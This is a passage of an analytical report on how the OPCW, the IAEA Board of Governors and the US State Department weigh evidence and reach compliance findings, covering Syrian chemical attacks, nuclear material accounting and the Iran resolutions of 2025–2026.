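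The Team began with 39 incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of a chemical weapon. It set aside six that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already ruled on. It picked nine of the other 33, giving priority to attacks with many casualties and plenty of apparently reliable evidence. It first investigated three of these, all attacks on the village of Ltamenah in one week of March 2017.

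### What reasonable grounds meant at Ltamenah

In its first report, OPCW (2020), the Investigation and Identification Team adopted the standard of reasonable grounds, which is lower than the balance of probabilities. It would name a perpetrator only if it had enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that this party was involved. The investigators considered this close to the "reasonable suspicion" that some other inquiries use. They also compared it with the threshold for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court, which is enough to start a prosecution but far from enough to convict.

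The Team had no power to compel witnesses or documents. It interviewed 20 people, reviewed statements they and others had given to earlier inquiries, and received help from 16 member states. Syria refused to recognise the Team or give its coordinator a visa. The Team drew no inference from this refusal, although a court might have held it against Syria. This probably made little difference to its findings, because it had a good deal of other evidence.

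The investigators started from four explanations. Somebody might have brought the chemicals to the site and released them there, an aircraft might have dropped them, or somebody might have fired them from the ground. Or there might have been no chemical attack, and opposition groups might have contaminated the site afterwards to blame the government, as Syria had often alleged. For each attack, they compared these explanations with the laboratory results and with evidence on the fighting, weather, munition, aircraft, debris and victims' symptoms.

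The investigators' best evidence on the sarin attacks of 24 and 30 March came from metal debris. The debris from 30 March included two filling plugs, which seal the holes through which a chemical bomb is filled. Both were intact and unopened, and specialists struggled to open them. Inside, they found chemicals consistent with Syria's own method of making sarin. Planting sarin inside a closed plug would have been much harder than splashing it over scrap metal. Munitions experts concluded that the bomb was very likely an M4000, a model that only Syria built.

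The laboratories also had samples of Syria's declared stock of DF, the main ingredient of its sarin. Chemists made new sarin from these samples, and its by-products closely resembled those in the debris from Ltamenah. This match alone would not rule out that somebody else had stolen Syrian sarin or bombs. But Syria had repeatedly stated that its stockpile had always been under its full control, and that by November 2013 it had destroyed its M4000s or used them up as conventional bombs. Syria made these statements in its own defence, but they removed theft, one of the better innocent explanations.

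The investigators considered whether the attack had been staged and where a forger might have found contaminated debris. They identified one Syrian testing range where the army had tried out chemical bombs in or before 2009, and armed groups had come near it in 2016 and 2017. But Syria had tested the M4000 bomb there with mustard gas, not sarin. Forgers would also have had to keep the fragments contaminated for years and plant them just as Syrian aircraft flew over. They would then have given the attack of 24 March almost no publicity, which would have defeated the purpose of staging it.

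On 25 March a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the Ltamenah hospital. The chemical evidence was much less conclusive in this case, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical and no single substance proves that chlorine gas was released. Soil near the cylinder contained more chloride than soil 50 or 150 metres away, which fits a leak from the cylinder but doesn't show who dropped it. The investigators relied instead on the hole in the roof, witnesses, video of a helicopter attacking the hospital, flight data, and the fact that no opponent of the government had aircraft in the area.

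The investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out all three attacks, which affected at least 106 people. They also wrote that they had come to see these conclusions as the only ones that could reasonably account for the evidence as a whole, which is a level of confidence well above the formal standard. The wording is close to the International Court of Justice's test for genocidal intent. A standard such as "reasonable grounds" sets a minimum, and the evidence that meets it may be considerably stronger.

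The same investigators, using the same standard, could not say who gave the orders. They were confident that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces. They had information that on 21 March, three days before the first attack, senior Republican Guard officers had passed on instructions to prepare items for the defence of Hama, a nearby city. The instructions went to two former members of the unit that had mixed and filled Syria's chemical weapons. Orders for chemical attacks came directly from the commander-in-chief, but he might have delegated the power to give them. The evidence was compatible with both possibilities, and the Team reported that it could not describe the chain of command "to the requisite degree of certainty".

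This gap mattered little under the treaty, because Syria was responsible for what its air force did, whoever signed the order. It would matter a great deal in a criminal trial of a general or a president, where the prosecution has to connect a particular person to the attack.

The public cannot check all of the reasoning because the OPCW blacked out the officers' names and classified the annex on the sarin chemistry. The annex is available only to member states, including Syria and its allies, so independent chemists could not read it.

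### From the crater to the laboratory

A laboratory result is only as reliable as the sample tested. Chain of custody is the documented record of who held a piece of evidence at each moment and how they protected it from tampering. The OPCW has a strict procedure for samples in its custody, which its investigators set out in an annex to the Ltamenah report.

Each sample has a code, a description and a numbered tamper-proof seal. At the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, staff check all three and divide the sample into parts, a step known as splitting. They pack the parts with positive controls, which contain a known substance that a competent laboratory ought to find, and negative controls, which don't contain it. The parts and controls go to two designated laboratories, outside institutes that the OPCW has approved. Both laboratories check the seals against the custody form and analyse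 the samples independently.

The control samples show whether a laboratory misses a nerve agent or reports one that is absent. Splitting each sample between two laboratories guards against errors that only one of them makes. If each laboratory wrongly reported sarin in one in every hundred clean samples, and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly report it in only one in ten thousand.

None of this protects against somebody who contaminates the sample before the OPCW seals it, because both halves would carry the contamination. That was the weak point at Ltamenah, a village in opposition territory in a war zone, where other people had collected the fragments before the OPCW received them. The investigators tried to cover the missing period with photographs, witnesses, the location data in digital files and videos that a forensic institute had authenticated. Footage from 30 March showed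 two bomb fragments without corrosion, while pictures from July showed the same pieces badly corroded. Together with interviews and location data, this helped to tie the fragments to the crater on the day of the attack. Such a reconstruction is weaker than an unbroken set of seals, which is one reason the investigators gave so much weight to the insides of the closed plugs.

### The dispute over Douma

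The best-known disagreement over the OPCW's evidence concerns Douma, a city near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. Government forces took control of the city shortly afterwards, and the Fact-Finding Mission first reached the site two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. The conclusion depended partly on two yellow gas cylinders, one on a rooftop and one on a bed under a hole in the ceiling.

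Two months later, an internal engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson leaked. He thought it more probable that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If so, opposition groups might have staged the scene. Other leaked papers showed that a second inspector, who had worked on the early stages of the inquiry, had objected to a draft report in June 2018. The inspector said that the draft overstated the chemical evidence, since some of the chlorine compounds were present only in traces, and that the victims' symptoms didn't fit chlorine. Russia and Syria cited the leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed inconvenient findings. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, joined calls for the organisation to hear the dissenting inspectors.

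The Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, replied in May 2019 that Henderson's paper concerned who was responsible, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's authority, and that he had directed it to the new Investigation and Identification Team. In February 2020 he published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. According to the inquiry, Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, and the second inspector had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias said the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and stood by the original conclusions.

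Much of this reply concerned the two inspectors' status, which has no bearing on how the cylinders got there. The Team's own investigation, OPCW (2023), gave a better answer. It examined 70 samples, 66 witness statements and more than 19,000 files, carried out trial drops of cylinders, and modelled their fall and the spread of the gas. The Team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40, and that the one on the rooftop had released chlorine so quickly and in such high concentrations that it killed 43 people, whom the investigators identified by name. Such high concentrations make rapid deaths easier to explain, which had been one of the difficulties with the earlier account.

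The investigators examined the alternative scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested and found no concrete information to support them. Critics could still object that the OPCW was reviewing its own work, but the trials and models addressed the engineering question directly and make the case for an air attack much stronger than it was in 2019.

### Kafr Zeita, with Syria's help

The Team published two other reports in these years, on attacks at Saraqib in 2018 and Marea in 2015. Its fifth, OPCW (2026), came out in January 2026 and covered a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. President Bashar al-Assad had fled in December 2024, and the new authorities had given the investigators full access to the country and to official documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with the Team.

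| | Ltamenah | Douma | Kafr Zeita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of attack | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 7 April 2018 | 1 October 2016 |
| Chemical | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Chlorine | Chlorine |
| Casualties | At least 106 affected | 43 named dead, dozens more affected | 35 named injured, dozens more affected |
| Witnesses | 20 interviews, plus earlier statements | 66 statements | 53 statements |
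| Laboratory evidence | Bomb parts, soil, Syrian stockpile samples | 70 samples | 13 samples |
| Access to Syria | Refused | Refused | Granted |

The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, which hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. They had far fewer samples than at Douma, but the OPCW had kept the remains of the cylinder since April 2017, and chemists could still look for signs of chlorine in its corrosion, paint and brass valve.

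Although the Team had official documents and a friendly government to work with, it again reported reasonable grounds rather than a higher standard of proof. A reader who saw only that phrase would not know that the investigators had worked under much better conditions than in 2020.

### How the members reached a verdict

The Team states in each report that it has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. After the Ltamenah report, that task passed to the member governments. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration of 2013. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things.

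The Conference voted on 21 April 2021. According to DW, 87 states supported the decision, 15 opposed it and 34 abstained. Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights. At a later Security Council meeting, according to a United Nations summary, Russia complained that the vote had broken the OPCW's longstanding practice of deciding by consensus.

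The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) shows how a verdict can be stated with more certainty than the finding behind it. The members condemned the attacks "as reported by" the investigators, and repeated that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria was responsible. Two paragraphs later they declared that Syria's use of chemical weapons "establishes" that it had failed to declare and destroy all of them. They had dropped the reservation without any new evidence. The inference is sound, because a state that drops sarin bombs in 2017 cannot have given up its whole stockpile in 2014. But a conclusion drawn from a finding can't be more certain than the finding unless other evidence supports it.

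Before the vote of July 2020, the OPCW's staff had reported they could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. But the members who voted never stated how sure they had to be. The operative paragraphs of their decision refer to situations that "contravene the provisions" of the treaty, and do not use the word "non-compliance".

The penalty legally depended on a missed deadline, which was much easier to prove than an air raid. Under Article XII, the Conference may suspend a member's rights if the Council has asked the member to fix a problem and it has failed to do so in time. Syria had indisputably missed its deadline. An innocent state might miss such a deadline too, since it cannot declare the factory behind an attack it didn't commit. The demand that Syria repair its 2013 declaration avoided this difficulty, because the declaration had gaps whether or not Syria had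 bombed Ltamenah.

The penalty was modest. Syria could no longer vote, seek a seat on the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings, and all its obligations continued. The members sent their decision to the Security Council, where Russia could veto anything stronger.

Syria could regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure the Council had demanded in 2020. After Assad's fall, the members relaxed this condition. In October 2025, the Council used the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) to welcome the chance of a working relationship after more than 11 years of obstruction. In November, the Conference let the Council restore Syria's rights in light of "any progress made", and added in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab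 Republic* (2025) that this created no precedent.

The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, six years to the day after its original demands. By then Syria had amended its declaration, but 19 of the 26 issues raised by the OPCW's staff were still open, according to Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, one of the groups the investigators had approached for information, and he describes the 2025 decision as an exception that applies only to Syria. The members had imposed the penalty on a government that obstructed them, and they lifted it because the next government cooperated, well before anyone could certify that the breach was over.

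The new access also produced physical evidence of what Syria had kept. In May 2026, the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at sites that Assad's government had never declared, Newsday reported. Its teams confirmed in August that 42 of the aerial bombs no longer existed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs support the members' 2021 inference that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they don't show which aircraft flew over Ltamenah. The evidence for that is still the plugs, the flight data and the witnesses.

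## Non-compliance without proof of a weapons programme: the IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance without deciding that it built a nuclear weapon, or even that it wanted one. Its findings usually concern a state's failure to declare nuclear material or plants, or its refusal to answer questions about them.

The obligations come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. The state must declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors then verify "the correctness and completeness" of the declarations, in the words of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2020). A declaration is correct if the declared material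 is there, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material.

### What the inspectors measure

Checking correctness is mostly bookkeeping. The IAEA divides a state's nuclear plants into areas, and the operator of each area takes stock about once a year. The difference between what the books predict and what the operator finds is the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

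The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is almost never exactly zero, even at a plant that has diverted nothing, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to state both the amount unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure.

Inspectors measure nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which somebody might make one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Before the war of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities, which is why Iran is often said to have had enough material for 10 weapons.

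For the most sensitive material, safeguards planners commonly aim for a 90% chance of detecting that a significant quantity is missing, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%.

Suppose a plant handling highly enriched uranium starts the year with 300 kg of uranium-235, receives 900 kg, ships out 880 kg and ends with 302 kg. The material unaccounted for is 300 + 900 − 880 − 302 = 18 kg. If each of the four figures has a standard error of 5 kg and the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is √(4 × 5²), or 10 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 16.5 kg, so the 18 kg at this plant would trigger it.

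If somebody had taken 25 kg, the material unaccounted for would average 25 kg and would exceed 16.5 kg about 80% of the time, which is below the detection goal of 90%. To reach the goal without more false alarms, the plant would have to reduce the combined error to about 8.5 kg. The chance of detecting a loss of 10 kg is only about 26%, so analysts also add up the balances over several years to look for a steady loss.

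The alarm is weak evidence of theft. A result of 18 kg is about four times as likely if 25 kg is missing as if nothing is, so an inspector who put the chance of a theft at 10% beforehand should raise that to about 31%. The sensible response is to measure again, look for deposits in the equipment and check the records.

The calculation also assumes that the operator's figures are genuine. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved the rest between visits. A state could quickly turn highly enriched uranium into a weapon, so a yearly stocktake would be too slow. The IAEA Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the agency's goal as detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

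Inspectors can't do a comparable calculation for completeness, because a secret plant has no recorded opening stock. They look for such plants with satellite images, trade records and cloth swabs that pick up microscopic particles. A particle of processed uranium at an undeclared site shows that somebody handled uranium there or brought in contaminated equipment, but not how much uranium there was or where it went. Most of the cases that have reached the Board concerned completeness, so the Board had no detection probability or false alarm rate to support its verdicts.

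### From the inspectors' report to the Board's vote

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. John Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office, concludes from this wording that the Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance (Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, 2009).

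*Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) describes a less direct path in practice. The Director General usually tries to settle a problem with the state first, which avoids embarrassing an innocent state, or the agency if its inspectors have made a mistake. If that fails, the Director General may warn the Board orally before sending anything in writing, and safeguards experts brief the governors on the technical evidence. The governors vote only when they cannot reach consensus.

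The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under the Director General, has also become more careful about who declares a state non-compliant. In July 1991 the Director General, Hans Blix, reported outright that Iraq had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and the Board then adopted the same conclusion. Since 2003 the Secretariat has no longer considered itself obliged to use the word "non-compliance". Findlay approves because this leaves responsibility for the judgement with the governments on the Board and helps the staff keep a reputation for neutrality.

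### "Not able to verify"

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 also lets the Board send the reports described in Article XII.C if it concludes that the inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons. Diversion means using nuclear material for a forbidden purpose.

The negotiators chose this test deliberately. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022) draws on a history of the negotiations by American participants, which the US government kept classified until the 1990s. The negotiators thought the IAEA was unlikely ever to be able to prove diversion, and they wanted the Board to be able to act when the agency's efforts had failed and suspicion remained. They also set inspectors the goal of detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors who discover that material is missing do not also have to find a weapon.

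Under paragraph 19, denying inspectors access helps to satisfy the test for a finding against a state. A rule that required proof of diversion would reward obstruction, because a state could escape a finding by denying access and leaving the inspectors with inconclusive evidence.

Paragraph 19 puts the burden on the inspected state, because unresolved doubt counts against it. Suppose the governors think there is a 20% chance that a state diverted material. They could not find on the balance of probabilities that it did, but they might be certain that the IAEA cannot rule it out. Under paragraph 19, the standard of proof applies only to the second claim, which is much easier to prove.

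The Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. In Carlson's view, the Board can't infer diversion simply from not knowing what a state did with its material. He thinks the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and that the Board should look seriously into any reasonable explanation. This is a fair rule for a finding of diversion, but requiring it under paragraph 19 would make that paragraph nearly redundant, since a Board that thought diversion more likely than not could find diversion outright. Carlson himself accepts that a state's refusal to cooperate is enough for a finding of non-compliance, with no finding on diversion.

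A state has little recourse if it thinks the Board is wrong. Safeguards agreements provide for arbitration, but paragraph 22 of INFCIRC/153 excludes disputes over paragraph 19 findings. According to a 2023 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), no one had ever used arbitration for other safeguards disputes.

An inability to verify has not always led to a finding of non-compliance. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel outside safeguards, and India's case was similar. The Director General stressed that neither country had broken its safeguards agreement, and both accepted additional safeguards.

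### A verdict without a definition

Neither the NPT nor INFCIRC/153 contains the word "non-compliance", and the Board has never defined it. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines it as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, which, taken literally, would include submitting a form late. Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the glossary has no legal status.

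The Board has found non-compliance in seven cases since 1991. The table lists them alongside South Korea and Egypt, whose breaches the Secretariat also reported to the Board.

| State and date | Main ground | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Reported to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret enrichment programme, uncovered after the Gulf War | 31–1–3 | Yes |
| Romania, 1992 | Secret plutonium work under the communist government, which its successor disclosed | No vote | Yes, for information |
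| North Korea, 1993 | Samples that contradicted its plutonium declaration; refusal of a special inspection | 28–2–4 | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | Weapons programme that Libya had disclosed and given up | No vote | Yes, for information |
| Iran, 2005 | Years of undeclared enrichment work and concealment | 22–1–12 | Yes, in 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | Undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | 17–6–11 | Yes |
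| Iran, 2025 | Failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared sites | 19–3–11 | Yes, in 2026 |
| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared experiments with enriched uranium and plutonium | No finding | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared experiments with small amounts of uranium and thorium | No finding | No |

Every safeguards agreement requires the state to declare its nuclear material, and South Korea and Egypt had failed to do so. Carlson's 2009 article compares them with the first five cases, each of which involved either evidence of a weapons purpose or obstruction of the inspectors. Romania and Libya had worked on weapons but cooperated once the facts were known. Iran's purpose was still under investigation, but it had obstructed inspectors and intended to expand its production. South Korea and Egypt had neither obstructed the inspectors nor planned to scale up their experiments, and Carlson attributes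 their failures to poor training, weak regulators and similar faults.

Because Carlson drew up the comparison after the votes, it shows only that the Board's decisions can be made to fit a consistent rule, not that the governors followed one. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, calls the Board's actions over Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistent and warns that they set bad precedents. Carlson considers Goldschmidt's approach too rigid, though he admits that politics delayed the first verdict on Iran. He writes that Iran's non-compliance was clear in 2003, but that governments waited because they feared Iran would stop cooperating or leave the treaty, and doubted that the Security Council could agree on a response.

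Carlson would like the Board to adopt guidelines, as Australia suggested in 2004. Findlay doubts they would help, because governments would argue about how to interpret them in the ambiguous cases where they needed guidance. Guidelines could at least require the governors to explain why they treated similar cases differently.

Votes in favour fell from 31 in 1991 to 17 in 2011, which Findlay also sees as evidence of growing politicisation. The decline may have other causes too, because the evidence and the Board's membership differed from case to case. Abstentions do not count towards the result, so the finding against Syria could pass with the support of fewer than half of the 35 governors.

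### The resolution of 12 June 2025

By June 2025, the IAEA had spent six years asking Iran about traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The Board had adopted five resolutions since 2020 urging Iran to cooperate, none of which found non-compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). It adopted the November 2022 resolution by 26 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions (The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*).

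The IAEA Board made two separate findings in its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In paragraph 3, it found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities "constitutes non-compliance". In paragraph 4, it found, under the Iranian version of paragraph 19, that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board used the word "non-compliance" only for the failure to cooperate.

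The preamble sets out the facts behind the two findings. The Director General had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three places had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. From 2009 to 2018, Iran had kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, then moved it to unknown locations. Some uranium from experiments with uranium metal in the late 1990s was also unaccounted for.

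The IAEA couldn't tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stocks or still kept it outside safeguards. Iran would have had a hidden store in 2025 only in the last case. The Board found Iran non-compliant without deciding between these possibilities. It based this finding on Iran's conduct, including what it described as cleaning up sites and giving explanations that were not technically credible.

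The Board also mentioned Iran's rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium as a serious concern, but did not list it as a breach. The NPT does not prohibit enrichment, and inspectors could still verify the declared stockpile at the time.

The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it and that two governors did not vote. The Board put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded the same day, saying it would open a new enrichment site and install better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Fordow plant.

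### The strikes and the charge of bias

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote. The United States joined in, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

Iran has argued ever since that the verdict served to justify the attack. In June 2026, its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even ONE gram" of nuclear material in Iran (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*). He called the resolutions a pretext for a long-planned war and accused the IAEA of serving a group of powerful members. He also complained that Iran accounted for more than 72% of the agency's verification work in states with the same kind of safeguards agreement and no additional protocol, an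 extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

The absence of a reported diversion doesn't rebut the Board's findings, since the Board never claimed one. It is also what one would expect if Iran had moved the material from Turquzabad before inspectors could examine it. Frequent inspections of declared plants reveal little about undeclared ones. In response to the charge of bias, Alvira distinguishes the Secretariat's technical work from the Board's decisions, which can be political. In her view, Iran used the attacks to draw attention away from safeguards problems it had left unsolved for years.

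Some of Iran's complaints are stronger. On the day the attacks began, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reminded the Board that IAEA members had declared armed attacks on peaceful nuclear plants a violation of the UN Charter. But the Board's resolution of June 2026 demands that Iran account for uranium at the bombed plants and does not mention the attacks. Its four sponsors included the United States, which took part in the bombing, and Britain.

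The standard of proof ought to be higher if governments may treat a verdict as a reason for air strikes. Alvira notes reports that Israel timed its strikes as a response to the resolution, and warns that people can easily mistake a non-compliance finding for proof of a secret weapons programme. The Board did not find that Iran had such a programme, and it did not authorise force, which only the Security Council can do in response to a safeguards breach.

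### The resolutions of 2026

Before the war, the dispute was about the IAEA's questions over small amounts of uranium from decades ago. Afterwards, it was about 440.9 kg of uranium close to weapons grade, which inspectors were supposed to check every month but could no longer account for.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections at the bombed sites. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand precise information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Safeguards work in Iran almost stopped.

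The Board passed another resolution on 10 June 2026 (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). It recalled its 2025 finding of non-compliance and regretted that Iran had not remedied it, citing as a new example Iran's refusal to give inspectors the information and access they needed to verify the declared uranium. The Board repeated that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion, and told Iran to supply a complete inventory and let inspectors check it. The vote was 21 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 10 abstentions (ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026)).

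Paragraph 19 fits these facts almost too easily, because it applies whenever the agency cannot verify, whatever the reason. An attack by another country could therefore satisfy the test. A finding of non-compliance, by contrast, requires some failure by the state itself. Under paragraph 76(d) of INFCIRC/153, a state that has good reason to keep inspectors out of a site for a while must promptly arrange another way for them to do their work. Carlson treats the absence of good-faith efforts to find an alternative as the mark of a refusal to cooperate.

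By that measure, Iran's position weakened over time. Rubble and the threat of more bombing are good reasons to delay a visit to a damaged plant, but poorer reasons to withhold a written account of where the uranium was when the bombs fell. When they introduced the June resolution, the four sponsors argued that Iran's cooperation fell far short of its duties even after allowing for its "extenuating circumstances" (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). Iran can answer that a list of storage places might be used to choose targets, and it has pressed the IAEA about keeping its information confidential.

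On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and the same three states voted against. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The sponsors argued that the Statute had required the report since the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, and that the Board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran time (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). The EU likewise called it a procedural step that the Statute requires, in a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance but sets no deadline, so the Board could wait 15 months.

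Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that the decision lacked a legal basis (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Najafi called the resolution a "political tool" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and told the Board that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that Iran had ever been in non-compliance and blamed the attacks for everything described as a violation (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). That defence applies to the missing stockpile figures but not to the Board's June 2025 verdict, which it reached before the bombing began.

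The report to the Security Council has had little practical effect so far. Russia and China can veto any new measures, and the Council's older sanctions had already come back into force in 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, though it promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Six days after that report, the four Western powers told the Board that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at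 Bushehr. The IAEA thinks that more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium is still at one site. It has never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 war, and it does not know exactly where the plant is.

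## Violation or compliance concern: how the US State Department grades its findings

The US government both assesses the evidence and judges compliance, tasks that the OPCW and the IAEA divide between inspectors and member states. The accused state cannot vote on the US judgment or appeal it. The State Department publishes these judgments in an annual compliance report, which distinguishes firm conclusions from suspicions more explicitly than either international body does.

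### Who writes the report

Section 2593a of title 22 of the United States Code requires the President to send Congress the report by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur, which gives the Director something close to a veto over the findings. The Secretary must also consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the country's most senior military officer, but they can only advise. If the President misses the deadline, the Director must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. The law, which PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* reproduces with its amendments, also requires each edition to discuss every significant compliance question raised since 1995 until it is resolved.

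The latest public edition is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, almost eight months after its deadline.

The department's arms control bureau leads the work and takes its facts mainly from the intelligence agencies. It also uses inspections and data exchanges under treaties, open sources, diplomatic contacts and whatever the accused state provides. Much of this material goes into SECRET and TOP SECRET annexes, which by law must include a detailed summary of the agencies' information, analysis and conclusions. Some findings appear only in the annexes, so the US government can find a state in breach without telling the public.

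The department also judges its own government, and in 2025 it found the United States in compliance with every obligation. However, the United States had stopped sending Russia data under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and had revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The department classed these steps as lawful countermeasures against Russian violations. That defence depends on Russia having violated the treaty, which the United States had also decided by itself.

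### What the grades mean

The US State Department uses "violation" or "non-compliance" for an act or omission that the United States "has determined" to be contrary to a state's obligations under a binding agreement. It uses "compliance concern" when the government has reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations, but factual or legal uncertainty has kept it from reaching a determination. For political commitments that are not legally binding, such as a voluntary halt to nuclear testing, the department uses "adherence" and "adherence concerns" instead.

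The table shows how it applied these grades in 2025.

| State | Agreement or promise | Main finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Biological Weapons Convention | Has an offensive weapons programme | Violation |
| Russia | Biological Weapons Convention | Kept and modernised the Soviet programme | Violation |
| Iran | NPT | Did not cooperate fully with the IAEA or supply early designs of new plants | Violation |
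| Iran | Biological Weapons Convention | Does research that could serve medicine or weapons | Concern |
| China | Biological Weapons Convention | Studies toxins with possible military uses; may not have destroyed an old programme | Concern |
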